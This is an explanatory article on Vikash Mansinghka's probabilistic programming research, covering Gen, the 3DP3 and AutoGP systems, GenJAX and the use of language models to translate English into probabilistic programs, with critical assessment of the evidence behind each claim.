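# Vikash Mansinghka on probabilistic programming and world models as a path to trustworthy AI

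## Mansinghka's argument for explicit models of the world

Vikash Mansinghka is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the developers of probabilistic programming, which *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* (Staton, 2025) defines as "writing statistical models by writing programs". A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, so it defines a probability distribution over possible outcomes. Engineers can run it forwards to simulate outcomes, or fix some of its outputs to observed values and infer what probably caused them. Most of the AI industry trains very large neural networks to predict data, and training determines what the networks represent internally. Mansinghka instead wants AI systems to contain an explicit world model, which represents how some part of the world works in code that people can read and edit, with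 probabilities on whatever is uncertain. He expects such systems to be cheaper and more reliable. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky et al., 2024), which he co-authored, describes the goal as "partners in thought" that people can trust.

Mansinghka runs MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project and is a principal research scientist in the brain and cognitive sciences department, according to MIT's undated profile, *Vikash Mansinghka*. The 2025 *Report to the President* from the MIT Quest for Intelligence, where he directed modeling and inference, lists him as on leave from MIT. He earned his undergraduate degrees in mathematics and computer science at MIT and stayed for a PhD under the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. His 2009 thesis on "natively probabilistic computation" won MIT's Sprowls dissertation award. A McGill University biography lists three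 companies he co-founded: Prior Knowledge, which Salesforce bought in 2012; Empirical Systems, which Tableau bought in 2018; and Common Sense Machines, founded in 2020. CHI-FRO, a nonprofit related to his work, began in 2023 to build "machine-executable models of the human mind", according to Convergent Research's *CHI-FRO*. It was incubated first by Convergent Research, which sets up nonprofits of this kind, and later by the Probabilistic Computing Foundation.

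The idea started as a programming language. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2008) presented an extension of Lisp for describing random processes. A procedure in Church defines a probability distribution over outputs, rather than a function from inputs to outputs as in Lisp. In *Natively probabilistic computation* (2009), Mansinghka applied the same idea to hardware. He designed stochastic circuits that implement the algebra of probability, much as ordinary digital circuits implement the algebra of true and false. By his account, they could handle models with hundreds of thousands of variables in real time. He argued that machines with uncertainty in their foundations might turn out to be more powerful and efficient than deterministic ones, and would be better suited to statistics and AI.

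Venture, which came next, is a language for programs that create or analyse other programs. Mansinghka explained its use to Lorica (2016), in *Introducing model-based thinking into AI systems*, with the example of the Automatic Statistician, a system from Zoubin Ghahramani's group. Given years of airline passenger numbers, that system describes their patterns in English, such as a rising trend, a twelve-month cycle and some spikes. Its builders found it very hard to make. Mansinghka's group rebuilt it in 60 lines of Venture by treating each candidate description as a small program and searching among the programs. This is called structure learning, because the machine infers which parts a model has and how they connect, as well as the numbers inside it. In the same interview, he warned that on hard problems the user has to supply hints about how to search as well as a model. That became the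 principle of programmable inference, in which the user writes the inference strategy along with the model and the system automates the mathematics that keeps the result valid. Gen, the group's current platform, is based on this principle.

### Traffic lights on a truck

In *Scaling Inference Mission*, a talk at MIT in November 2022, Mansinghka (2022) showed the display of a Tesla driving behind a truck that was carrying traffic lights. The car's vision system mistook them for working traffic lights, and the display showed them flying towards the car.

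A probabilistic program of two lines is enough to show the alternative. All the numbers in it are fictitious.

```
carried  ~ flip(0.01)
constant ~ flip(0.8 if carried else 0.001)
```

The first line holds the priors, the probabilities before any evidence: 0.01 that a set of lights is riding on a vehicle, 0.99 that it stands fixed at a junction. The second line covers what the camera would record in each case. Fixed lights get nearer as the car drives on, so they keep a constant distance with a chance of only 0.001 (through some tracking error, say). Carried lights do so with a chance of 0.8. Now suppose the camera does record a constant distance. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each explanation by the probability of the data under that explanation, and divides by the total:

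P(carried | constant) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.008 / 0.00899 ≈ 0.89

The result, 0.89 for "carried" and 0.11 for "fixed", is the posterior: the probabilities of the possible explanations once the data are in. Inference, in this field, means computing or approximating the posterior. (In industry the word usually means running a trained neural network.)

The sum is easy to do by hand with two explanations, but a real street has far too many, since every object could be in many places and moving at many speeds. For these cases the group uses sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which keeps a large set of weighted guesses, called particles, and updates them as data arrive. Suppose there are 1,000 particles, with about 10 starting as "carried" and 990 as "fixed", and the observation is split into three frames. In each frame, the distance stays the same with probability 0.1 if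 the lights are fixed and 0.928 if they are carried, independently of the other frames. Over three frames, these probabilities multiply to the 0.001 and 0.8 above. After each frame, the algorithm weights every particle by the probability of that frame under its guess, then draws 1,000 new particles in proportion to the weights, which copies the good guesses and drops the bad. The "carried" group grows from 10 to about 86, then to 465, then to 890, which matches the exact answer.

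This can fail with fewer particles. With 50, there is about a 60% chance that none of them starts as "carried", and copying cannot add a guess that was never in the set. So the machine can miss an explanation even though the model contains it.

Whether 0.89 deserves any trust depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. Out of 100 scenes that get a posterior of 0.89, the lights should be on a truck in about 89. Calibration depends in turn on the prior. If carried lights make up one case in ten thousand rather than one in a hundred, the same calculation gives about 0.07, and a car acting on 0.89 would be far too confident. Bayes' rule keeps the conclusions consistent with the assumptions but does not make the assumptions true. The explicit model has the more modest advantage that the 0.01 sits in a line of code where an engineer can find it,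 argue about it and change it.

The program does worse if the right explanation, "carried", is deleted. "Fixed" is then the only explanation left, so its prior and posterior are both 1 whatever the camera records. The program assigns certainty to the wrong explanation, which is roughly what happened with the Tesla. The only remaining sign of trouble is that the data had a probability of just 0.001 under "fixed". A low probability doesn't by itself show that a model is wrong, since any particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses also has a probability of about 0.001. It is suspicious here because the program gave a probability of 0.999 to the opposite outcome, that the lights would come closer. An engineer has to write a check to catch this, because the problem can't be seen in the posterior alone.

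Mansinghka's remedy is to represent uncertainty explicitly in the model. In a summer-school lecture, *Embodied Cognition*, Mansinghka (2024) showed a simulated robot whose program started with the wrong room as its position. The program also had a variable for how much to trust the sensors. When the robot rolled out into the corridor and the walls did not match the map, the program first gave more probability to the sensors being unreliable. But a sudden failure of all the sensors is itself an unlikely explanation, so the program then shifted probability towards a different position on the map, and the robot recovered.

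The same method works in the truck example. Suppose the weakened program also includes a catch-all hypothesis that the tracker is faulty, with a prior probability of 0.001 and a 0.5 chance that a faulty tracker reports a constant distance. The posterior probability of a fault is then about a third. A fault is still the wrong diagnosis, but this is enough doubt to slow a car down. The method does require someone to think of adding the catch-all.

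### The case against purely neural AI

Mansinghka's first complaint is brittleness. Besides the truck, he pointed to T-shirts whose printed texture makes the wearer invisible to a perception system, and said that such failures persist despite exponentially growing spending and training on simulated data. In 2024 he added a video of a car's perception system flickering between interpretations of a horse-drawn buggy directly ahead, and remarked that a person who perceived things that way would seem delirious.

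In his 2022 talk, Mansinghka illustrated the problem of cost with Argo AI, a self-driving company that had just shut down. Its system was still improving, but he said nobody could tell, even to within an order of magnitude, how much money it would take to reach the next level of autonomy. He did not deny that more data improves performance, and two years later he said outright that it does. But he argued that performance eventually levels off, and that no one can predict at what level.

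Mansinghka's argument also concerns how much data neural networks need. Children learn to drive golf carts in minutes, and so do orangutans (there are videos), while networks train on millions of miles of driving. Mansinghka said that everyone trusts the children's and orangutans' eyesight, though nobody should trust their judgment. A listener at the 2024 lecture objected that people have built the machines, and much of the environment, to suit bodies like ours. Mansinghka replied that even larval zebrafish hunt their prey in three dimensions, in a world nobody arranged for them. That answers the objection, but the comparison with networks is still not quite fair. The zebrafish got its visual system from evolution, and the child has had years of looking at things, while a network that starts from random weights has had neither. The comparison does support the view that a lot of structure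 should be in place before learning starts, and Mansinghka proposes to write that structure as code.

The last complaint matters most for trust. In an abstract at McGill University, Mansinghka wrote that probabilistic programs, "unlike neural networks", can report what they know and what they don't. For example, an early prototype in the 2022 talk accounted for the floor and ceiling in a depth image of a room and marked the chairs and tables as unexplained, because its model contained no furniture. But his contrast with neural networks is too strong. Neural networks also output probabilities, accurate or not, and the two-line program above reports complete certainty about something false if one hypothesis is removed.

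Most of this evidence is also anecdotal. A clip of phantom traffic lights shows that the failure happens, but not how often it happens or whether a probabilistic system would do better overall on the same road.

In 2022, Mansinghka called the neural approach "undeniably powerful". He recalled that when he was a graduate student, he and everyone around him "just knew" that this kind of machine learning didn't work, "and we were wrong". He explained that he wrote his own gradient code (the calculus that tells a network how to adjust itself), and it was often buggy. He and many others began to succeed once Google's TensorFlow library automated the mathematics. He thinks probabilistic programming is now going through the same change, and until about 2020 he was telling people to wait before using it. His experience suggests that poor tools might make a good idea look hopeless for years, but it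 is also a case of an expert being confidently wrong about the limits of neural networks. His own systems use neural networks too. In the data-analysis prototype from the same talk, a large neural model translates an English question into a query, and a probabilistic program computes the answer.

### The critique since 2022

In the 2022 talk, Mansinghka predicted that Silicon Valley's data-centred, simulation-heavy approach to driving "can't produce a technology that's globally deployable". As a test of his own approach, he proposed moving a perception system's model from Boston to Bombay "without hitting anyone or anything".

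Neural driving has advanced well beyond where it was when Argo closed, so the closure did not show that the approach had reached its limit. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that Waymo's AI model has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. It also reports that Waymo cars can still drive in inexplicable circles or run over a neighbourhood cat. The complaint about data has therefore held up well, since 200 million miles is hundreds of human driving lifetimes, and the complaint about odd failures has held up in part. The claim about deploying "globally" is harder to judge. Total mileage does not show how a system copes in a city it has never seen, and a company could in principle expand worldwide by gathering fresh data in each place, which would make global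 deployment slow and expensive but not impossible. The alternative has not been proven on the road either. For the year to June 2025, the MIT Quest for Intelligence lists benchmark results for the group's 3D vision prototype but no road trial.

"World model" has become a fashionable term, but it usually means something different from what Mansinghka means by it. The startups that Transformer describes are raising billions for neural networks that learn to predict how a scene will change, and whose contents engineers cannot open and edit. Much of the disagreement with Mansinghka is about whether a network trained only to predict ends up with a sound model of the world anyway. The article gives one result on each side. Researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and its internal activity came to represent the board. Others trained networks that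 predicted driving directions in New York almost without error, but found an internal map full of nonsensical routes. The second result is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on such a system, because the accurate predictions gave no sign of the faulty map.

Trust also requires more than accurate beliefs. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, the first home of CHI-FRO, told Transformer that language models may be safer than AI closer to neuroscience because they pick up a rough version of human values from human text. The article's example of the danger is reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, which is not Mansinghka's design. But part of the concern still applies to his design, because a world model can give the probable results of an action, but the preferences among those results have to come from somewhere else.

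The programme's position has not softened. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) sets out the shared outlook, in which language is one ingredient alongside probabilistic programs. Mansinghka himself co-authored *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot et al., January 2026), which presents a new language and compiler for running many probabilistic computations in parallel. ProbComp's *Probabilistic Computation Project* makes the broadest claims. It presents the work as "an alternative shot-on-goal for AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and credits the group's stochastic hardware with 100 to 10,000 times better power efficiency on suitable workloads, but gives no measurements to support that figure. The text is unsigned and sits on the website of the Takasu Laboratory at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, whose own papers are mostly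 about recommender systems, though its "we" refers to the MIT project. It is best read as the project's prospectus rather than Mansinghka's personal statement. The MIT Quest for Intelligence more cautiously describes matching human intelligence with 100 to 1,000 times less computation than deep learning as a goal.

If perception did become that cheap, cameras that understand a scene in three dimensions could be everywhere. Mansinghka raised this possibility in 2022, citing "serious risks to privacy and safety". He thought a university that argues for stringent regulation might handle some of those risks better than for-profit corporations could, "at least on their own". He was talking about 3D perception, not AI in general, and he proposed no particular rule. The group has been involved in business since then. The MIT Quest for Intelligence counts the founding of "GenWeb and other for-profit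 startups" to spread the software in industry among the accomplishments of the year to June 2025.

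## Gen and the systems built with it

Writing down a model like the one for the truck takes minutes. Computing its posterior is harder, and before Gen there were two usual ways to do it. Users could give the model to a system with a built-in, general-purpose inference algorithm. This requires no mathematics from the user, but the algorithm can't exploit anything the user knows about the problem, and it may be too slow to be useful. In 2022, Mansinghka said that Google could perhaps run generic methods for years until they worked, but a single brain could not. Alternatively, programmers could write a separate algorithm for each model by hand. Such an algorithm can run much faster, but programmers have to derive and code the probability formulas themselves, and a mistake in a formula rarely crashes the program, which instead returns a plausible but wrong posterior.

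Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues (2019), in *Gen*, used programmable inference to avoid both problems.

### Traces and what Gen does with them

A model in Gen, called a generative function, is ordinary code in which every random choice has a name. Each run produces a trace, which records the choices and their values. The truck program has two random choices, "carried" and "constant", so one possible trace is carried = no, constant = no.

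Gen turns each generative function into a small set of operations on traces. The operation names below come from GenJAX, the newest version of Gen, and the numbers come from the truck program.

| Operation | What it does | In the truck program |
|---|---|---|
| simulate | Runs the program freely and returns a trace with its probability | Usually carried = no, constant = no, with probability 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.989 |
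| assess | Computes the probability of a complete trace | For carried = yes, constant = yes: 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 |
| generate | Fixes some choices to the data, samples the rest and returns a weight | With constant = yes, the weight is 0.8 for a "carried" trace and 0.001 for a "fixed" one |
| update | Changes choices in an existing trace and returns the new probability divided by the old | From "fixed" to "carried": 0.008 / 0.00099 ≈ 8.1 |

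Users assemble inference algorithms from these parts. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), for example, keeps a single trace and repeatedly proposes changes to it. Suppose the camera has recorded a constant distance and the trace has the value "fixed". The algorithm calls update to try "carried". The ratio is above 1, so it accepts the change. The ratio for changing back to "fixed" is about 0.12, so it accepts that change only about one time in eight. Over a long run, the trace holds "carried" 89% of the time, which is the posterior from the earlier calculation. The user chose which variable to change and Gen supplied the ratios, so an engineer can later edit the 0.01 in the model without having to derive anything again.

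A neural network can also do the proposing. Suppose a network looks at the image and gives "carried" a probability of 0.5. With 50 particles, about half now start there, and the chance of missing the explanation falls from about 60% to less than one in a trillion. Each particle gets a weight equal to its probability under the model divided by the probability that the network proposed it:

- carried: 0.008 / 0.5 = 0.016
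- fixed: 0.00099 / 0.5 = 0.00198

The "carried" share of the total weight is again 0.89. The network has guided the search without changing the answer, even though its own estimate was far off. But if the network never proposed "carried", the weights could not correct the error. An earlier report on *Gen* by Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues (2018) describes programs that combine models in the Julia language with neural networks written in TensorFlow in this way.

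### How fast it was, and for whom

The 2019 paper compared Gen with existing systems on object tracking, estimating body poses from depth images and finding the structure of time series. Gen was sometimes faster by several orders of magnitude. In the tracking benchmark, quoted alongside Matheson's *Gen, a new AI programming language from MIT* (2019), part of the gain came from the user's knowledge of the problem and part from better engineering. The program had to use noisy measurements to follow an object moving along a known path of straight segments. A proposal designed for this problem gave accurate results in a tenth of the time that a generic proposal needed. Gen's generic version was also significantly faster than the same algorithm in Turing, Anglican and Venture.

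In *A design proposal for Gen*, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2018) benchmarked an early prototype of Gen and found it about 7,500 times faster than Venture and about 1.4 times slower than a sampler coded by hand in Julia. The comparison with the hand-coded sampler is more informative because it shows how much speed is lost by automating the mathematics, whereas the comparison with Venture mostly shows how slow Venture was.

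In MIT News' *New AI programming language goes beyond deep learning*, Cusumano-Towner also named people with less expertise in computer science or mathematics among Gen's intended users. Later accounts are more guarded about Gen's accessibility. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) calls programmable inference Gen's biggest strength, but also a challenge for beginners. *Inferring Signaling Pathways with Probabilistic Programming* (2020), a biology paper, describes starting with simple prototypes in Gen and improving them step by step, and notes that Gen requires users to design the inference procedure. Users still need to know what makes a good proposal, even though Gen handles the derivations.

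### Proposals that are programs

The weights in the truck example were easy to compute because the network's proposal came with a single known probability, but many useful proposals don't come with one. Suppose a tracker picks one of several detectors at random and then picks a point near the position that detector reports. The same point could have come from any of the detectors, so its probability is a sum over all of them. When a proposal makes dozens of internal choices, it can produce the same result in far too many ways to sum over.

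Lew, Matheos and colleagues (2023), in *SMCP3*, solved this by pairing two probabilistic programs. The forward program starts from the old guess and proposes a new one. The backward program starts from the new guess and proposes the old guess and the internal choices that could have led from one to the other. Gen then multiplies the particle's weight by

(new model probability × backward probability) / (old model probability × forward probability)

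Both proposal probabilities now refer to one particular route, so there is no need to sum over routes. A poor backward program makes the weights noisier, so more particles are needed, but the weights remain correct on average. Before SMCP3, researchers who wanted proposals this elaborate had to derive the weights by hand. Lew and colleagues tried the method on 3D object tracking, state-space models (which follow a hidden quantity over time) and data clustering, and found that it could give better estimates with less computation.

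The AI researcher Stuart Russell co-authored the paper. *SMCP3* (2023), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, connects the method to alignment because an AI that represents its uncertainty about what a person wants can act cautiously or ask. The paper applies the method to objects and clusters rather than human preferences, so alignment is a motivation for the work and not yet a result.

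### 3DP3: checking a neural network's view of a table

*3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) applied Gen to a standard robotics problem, working out the pose (position and orientation) of each object in an image that includes depth readings. The program treats vision as computer graphics in reverse. It describes how a scene comes about, renders the depth image that the scene would produce, and searches for scenes whose rendering matches what the camera recorded.

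The program represents each object as a grid of small cubes, with a probability that each cube is solid. It learns these shapes from five synthetic images per object, and the shapes remain uncertain where the images don't show a part, such as the inside of a mug. A tree called a scene graph records which objects lie flat against which others. The prior allows contact without requiring it, so a clamp can rest on a box or stand apart from it. When the program compares a rendering with the camera's data, it allows each observed point to be either close to a rendered surface or a stray reading from anywhere, so a few bad readings don't ruin the match.

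On real images, the search starts from poses estimated by DenseFusion, a neural network. The program then adjusts the poses and tries reattaching objects at different places in the tree. It accepts or rejects each change using an MCMC test like the one above.

Gothoskar and colleagues tested 3DP3 on YCB-Video, a dataset with 2,949 real test images of 21 types of household object. Both systems were given the identities of the objects in each image. For six of the objects, the table shows the share of poses with an average error below half a centimetre. The middle column shows results for a version of 3DP3 without contact relationships.

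| Object | DenseFusion | 3DP3 without contacts | 3DP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Large clamp | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Bowl | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Cracker box | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Mug | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Tuna can | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

3DP3 scored higher than DenseFusion on 17 of the 21 object types, lower on three and the same on one. Where the gains were largest, most of the improvement came from checking estimates against a rendering, and knowledge of contacts added a few points more. With the threshold relaxed to 2 centimetres, the systems tied on 17 types, so on this dataset the model mostly made good estimates more precise. The paper also shows frames in which 3DP3 corrects a badly wrong estimate from DenseFusion, but such corrections barely change the 2-centimetre scores.

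The differences were much larger on 2,000 synthetic images of harder scenes, where 3DP3 ran without DenseFusion's help. For a single cracker box on a table, 3DP3's estimate was within a centimetre 98% of the time, against 39% for DenseFusion and 2% for Robust6D, another neural system. When the box was partly out of view, the figures were 60%, 1% and 0%. Results were mixed when another object partly hid the target, and DenseFusion did better on two of the five objects at the half-centimetre threshold. Gothoskar and colleagues designed this test themselves around unfamiliar viewpoints, occlusion and contact, the conditions their model describes. The results are good evidence that an explicit model can cope with views that are unfamiliar to a neural network, but a test designed by someone else would provide stronger evidence.

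According to the 2021 paper, 3DP3 was about 20 times slower than DenseFusion. In November 2022, Mansinghka said it was about eight times slower. The model also allowed solid objects to pass through one another and did not check whether a pile would stand up. To learn a new object's shape, it needed images with that object alone in the scene.

### AutoGP: finding the pattern in a time series

3DP3 infers the arrangement of a scene within a model that people designed, while AutoGP also infers the form of the model. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery*, Saad, Patton and colleagues (2023) built AutoGP in Gen to forecast a single series of numbers, such as monthly sales, without an expert choosing the kind of model.

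AutoGP uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. A formula called a kernel sets how the values at any two times are related, and so what sort of curve is likely. AutoGP writes each kernel as a short program in a tiny language that a person can read. The language's basic terms include LINEAR for trends and PERIODIC for cycles, and AutoGP can add them, multiply them or switch from one to another at a changepoint. LINEAR + PERIODIC describes a trend with steady seasonal swings, while LINEAR × PERIODIC describes swings whose size changes with the trend.

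The search uses SMC, with kernels as the particles and the data arriving in batches. After each batch, AutoGP also tries to improve every kernel by editing its formula and parameters, using an MCMC test to accept or reject each edit. Unlike copying existing particles, an edit can introduce a new explanation of the data. For example, it can turn LINEAR into LINEAR + PERIODIC and keep the slope already learned. Such edits often fail because the randomly chosen period is wrong, so the kernel fits badly even though its formula is right. AutoGP therefore tries several sets of parameters and picks among them according to fit, with a correction that keeps the posterior valid. In the paper's example, five sets were enough for almost every edit of this kind to be accepted.

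On eight datasets, SMC often reached a given accuracy 10 to 100 times faster than earlier methods for the same family of models. Saad and colleagues then ran AutoGP on 1,428 monthly economic series from the M3 forecasting competition, predicting up to 18 months ahead. The nine competitors included standard statistical methods, Facebook's Prophet and two neural networks (an LSTM and a Temporal Fusion Transformer). AutoGP had the lowest overall error on all three measures. Its point forecasts were more than 14% better and its 95% intervals more than 6% better. On two of the measures, its advantage was statistically significant only from the fifth month on.

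AutoGP's win over neural networks is a little less impressive than it sounds, because an earlier study had already found that statistical methods consistently beat machine learning on these series. But AutoGP also beat the statistical methods, which were harder to beat. Deep-learning ensembles later proved competitive with statistical ones on M3, but Saad and colleagues left them out of the comparison, citing the time needed to tune the four networks, which ranged from 507 to 3,193 hours each. They also reported the best of ten random runs for each method. This shows what a method can do but favors methods whose results vary, since a forecaster can't know beforehand which run will be best.

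AutoGP took 35 seconds per series on average, about the same as the LSTM and a twelfth of the Transformer's time. Prophet took less than one second. AutoGP's running time grows with the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the data makes it eight times longer. Saad and colleagues suggest approximations for series longer than about 10,000 points. Astronomers have since taken up the approach in *gallifrey* (2025), which uses SMC to learn Gaussian-process structure in astronomical time series.

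Neither benchmark includes a neural system newer than 2021, so the results show that explicit models could beat respectable networks of that period, but not how they would do against current ones. Both tasks were also narrow. 3DP3 started with a list of the objects to look for, and AutoGP came with a vocabulary suited to trends and seasons. Where people can supply that much structure, or the program can learn it from a few examples, the approach is accurate and sometimes fast. A system that has to handle whatever appears on a street needs a much broader model, and neither experiment tests whether anyone can build one.

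### Models of tables

The group has also applied the idea to databases. CrossCat learns which columns of a table depend on one another and which rows are alike, and BayesDB lets users query the learned model in a language similar to SQL, the standard database language. GenSQL (2024) extends SQL so that a single query can combine stored records with probabilities from a model. PClean cleans dirty data. Its user writes a short program describing what correct records look like and how errors arise, and PClean infers the likely original values of misspelt or missing entries.

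In 2022, Mansinghka listed data cleaning and automated data modelling among the areas with state-of-the-art results. He showed learned models of clinical-trial data from the drug company Takeda, genetic data from the Broad Institute, salary surveys and US census records. Each plot showed synthetic data from the model over the real data, and he judged the fits "pretty good". Comparing them by eye is a sensible first check, but it gives little information about rare combinations of values, which are often what an analyst is looking for.

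### GenJAX: many guesses at once

Most of these methods improve with more guesses, and a graphics processor (GPU) is good at doing the same calculation thousands of times in parallel. GenJAX, which Becker and colleagues presented in January 2026, runs Gen's operations on GPUs. It is built on JAX, a Python library with an operation called vmap that turns a function for one item into a function for a whole array. In GenJAX, vmap also works on probabilistic programs and inference algorithms, so a user can write code for one particle and apply vmap to get code for 100,000.

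GenJAX stores the traces of a thousand particles of the truck program as one record, in which "carried" is a list of a thousand values, because GPUs handle long lists efficiently. If particles need to follow different branches of a program, the system computes both branches for all of them and keeps the result that applies to each. This wastes some computation but lets the GPU run the same instructions for every particle. Applying JAX's ordinary vmap to code that already contains a random seed would give every particle the same "random" number, so GenJAX vectorises the program first and then gives each particle its own seed.

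In a test that inferred the bias of a coin from 50 flips with 2,000 samples, GenJAX took 0.106 milliseconds and hand-written JAX code took 0.105. NumPyro, a rival system also based on JAX, took 0.151. GenJAX adds so little running time because its compiler removes Gen's bookkeeping before the program runs. GenJAX was also nearly as fast as hand-written code on a curve-fitting problem.

The choice of algorithm still mattered on a GPU. When Becker and colleagues added outliers to the curve-fitting data and an "outlier" variable to the model, 100,000 simple guesses nearly filled the GPU's memory and still gave poor fits. An algorithm that alternated between identifying outliers and adjusting the curve fit the data well. The choice also mattered in their simulation of a robot locating itself on a known map by measuring distances to the walls. The best method tried a small grid of positions, found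 the one that best matched the measurements and proposed a location nearby. It used five particles and took 2.4 milliseconds. The two alternatives used 200 particles each, took 51 and 135 milliseconds, and were less accurate.

GenJAX gains speed on a GPU by restricting what users can write. JAX requires the size of every array to be set before the program runs, so GenJAX requires a fixed limit on the length of loops. The robot simulation easily meets this requirement. A program that keeps adding objects to a scene, or terms to a formula as AutoGP does, would need a maximum size set in advance.

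## Joining language models to probabilistic programs

All the systems described so far require somebody to write code. For example, a user who wants to ask the truck program a question has to put the model, the data and the question into a programming language. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are good at turning English into code, so Mansinghka and his collaborators have used them to do this translation. They have also built systems in which a probabilistic program controls what a language model writes.

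### From a sentence to a posterior

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023), which Mansinghka co-authored, proposes answering questions by using a language model as a translator. The language model turns each sentence into code in Church, a probabilistic programming language from 2008, and Church's inference engine computes the answer.

Their opening example is a tug-of-war tournament. The researchers wrote a short Church program for the general mechanics. Each player has a strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and a laziness between 0 and 1, which governs how often the player slacks off in a match. The user then tells the story in English. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on source code, translates it after seeing the tournament program and a handful of sample translations. Slightly simplified, the code looks like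 this:

| English | Church |
|---|---|
| Josh won against Lio. | `(condition (won-against '(josh) '(lio)))` |
| Even working as a team, Lio and Alex still could not beat Josh! | `(condition (not (won-against '(lio alex) '(josh))))` |
| Would Gabe beat Josh? | `(query (won-against '(gabe) '(josh)))` |

A "condition" line encodes a fact and a "query" line encodes a question. Church answers by brute force. It draws a strength and a laziness for every player, simulates the matches, and discards the tournament if any result contradicts a condition. In the example, it kept 1,000 tournaments that met every condition. Josh's average strength in them was a little under 70, and Gabe, a newcomer, had a 23.9% chance of beating him.

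Then Gabe does beat Josh, and what this implies about Gabe depends on what else the user has said. Gabe is probably strong if Josh is rarely lazy, but if Josh has a "propensity to slack off", he may not have been trying. This follows from Bayes' rule, without anyone having written a special rule for it, because Josh's laziness and Gabe's strength are competing explanations of the same result.

The paper gives similar examples about family relationships, physical scenes, and people with goals and plans, adding a graphics engine, a physics simulator or a planning algorithm where needed. The language model then writes new concepts, and even whole world models, from English descriptions. Wong and colleagues chose the examples for clarity and call the paper "a prospective one", so it offers demonstrations rather than a benchmark.

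The obvious risk is mistranslation. Codex's code leaves out "even working as a team", which hints that Lio and Alex cooperated well. Codex also had to put numbers on vague phrases, so "pretty strong" became a strength above 60 and "real slackers" a laziness above 0.9. These losses do little harm in a model with no variable for teamwork. But if Codex had dropped the "not" in the second row, Church would have discarded every tournament in which Josh won that match and computed a valid posterior from the wrong evidence.

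### Tests against human judgment

Tan Zhi-Xuan and Lance Ying, working with Mansinghka and Tenenbaum, have since compared systems of this kind with people. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant for people who give vague instructions. In the main test, a player crosses a maze towards one of four gems, some behind locked doors, and may ask for a red key when there are three red keys.

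CLIPS assumes that the player has planned what both of them will do and has mentioned part of that plan. For each gem, it works out such a plan and computes how probable the player's moves would be, while a language model scores how probable the player's words would be. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior over the gems, and CLIPS takes the action with the lowest expected cost. It can therefore help before the goal is certain. When asked to unlock "the red door" when there are two, it picks the one that leads to both likely gems.

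CLIPS infers what the player wants only from what the player does and says, not from its own behaviour. If it had stood still so far and treated that as part of the player's plan, it would conclude that the player wants something that requires no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed 100 participants 15 of these problems each. CLIPS's probabilities for the goals correlated with the average human ratings at r = 0.93, and its choices of help at r = 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It also gave the true goal a higher average probability (0.74) than people did (0.67). That average fell to 0.55 when CLIPS used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the actions, so combining them improved its inferences. Its main limit is scale, because it considers every possible goal in turn. This is feasible for four gems, or for the 6 to 12 household chores in a second test, but not for everything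 a person might want.

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) moved from goals to beliefs with a system called LaBToM. The player now has to find keys hidden in boxes. The researchers asked 42 people to write sentences about the player's beliefs, such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty." Another 94 people rated sentences about the player's current beliefs, and 104 rated sentences about the player's initial beliefs. LaBToM translates each sentence into a formal language of belief and uses Gen to infer the player's beliefs from the route taken. For example, a player who walks away from box 3 probably doesn't expect to find the key there.

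LaBToM's scores correlated with the human ratings at r = 0.76, compared with 0.10 for a version that assumed the player already knew where every key was. LaBToM needs numerical thresholds for words such as "might" (0.2) and "must" (0.95). Ying and colleagues fitted these thresholds to the same ratings they used for scoring, so the 0.76 is somewhat inflated. The full model still beat the simplified ones when Ying and colleagues deliberately chose bad settings for it.

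In the same study, the language model translated 91% of 125 sentences correctly in meaning, and replacing its translations with hand-checked ones raised the correlation to 0.81. Translation was therefore a minor source of error for single sentences about boxes and keys. It would matter more in a long conversation. If errors were independent, the model would translate ten sentences in a row correctly only about 39% of the time.

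The translator's accuracy depended heavily on the target language. LaBToM's formal language has terms such as "believes" and "might". When the same translator had to write out the underlying probability comparisons instead, accuracy fell to 42%, although both notations can express the same things. In one failure, it translated "The player believes that box 3 is empty" into code meaning that the player believes it and that it is true. That code is grammatical, so it would have passed a syntax check, and exact inference would have evaluated a different claim from the one in English.

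According to Tenenbaum, the first experimental test of the translation approach, before CLIPS and LaBToM, was in physics. A language model turned descriptions of red and yellow block towers on a table into simulations, which predicted whether a bump would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. The predictions matched human judgments almost as well as an earlier model's had when people judged from pictures.

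Agreement with people is a reasonable goal for cognitive science but weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because people often make the same mistakes as one another. The probability CLIPS assigns to the true goal is more useful for judging trustworthiness, though an average of 0.74 doesn't show whether the system is well calibrated.

### Steering a language model with a program

LaBToM's translator always produced grammatical code because a probabilistic program controlled it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. The usual way to enforce a rule is to block any token that would immediately break it, but this can badly distort the result.

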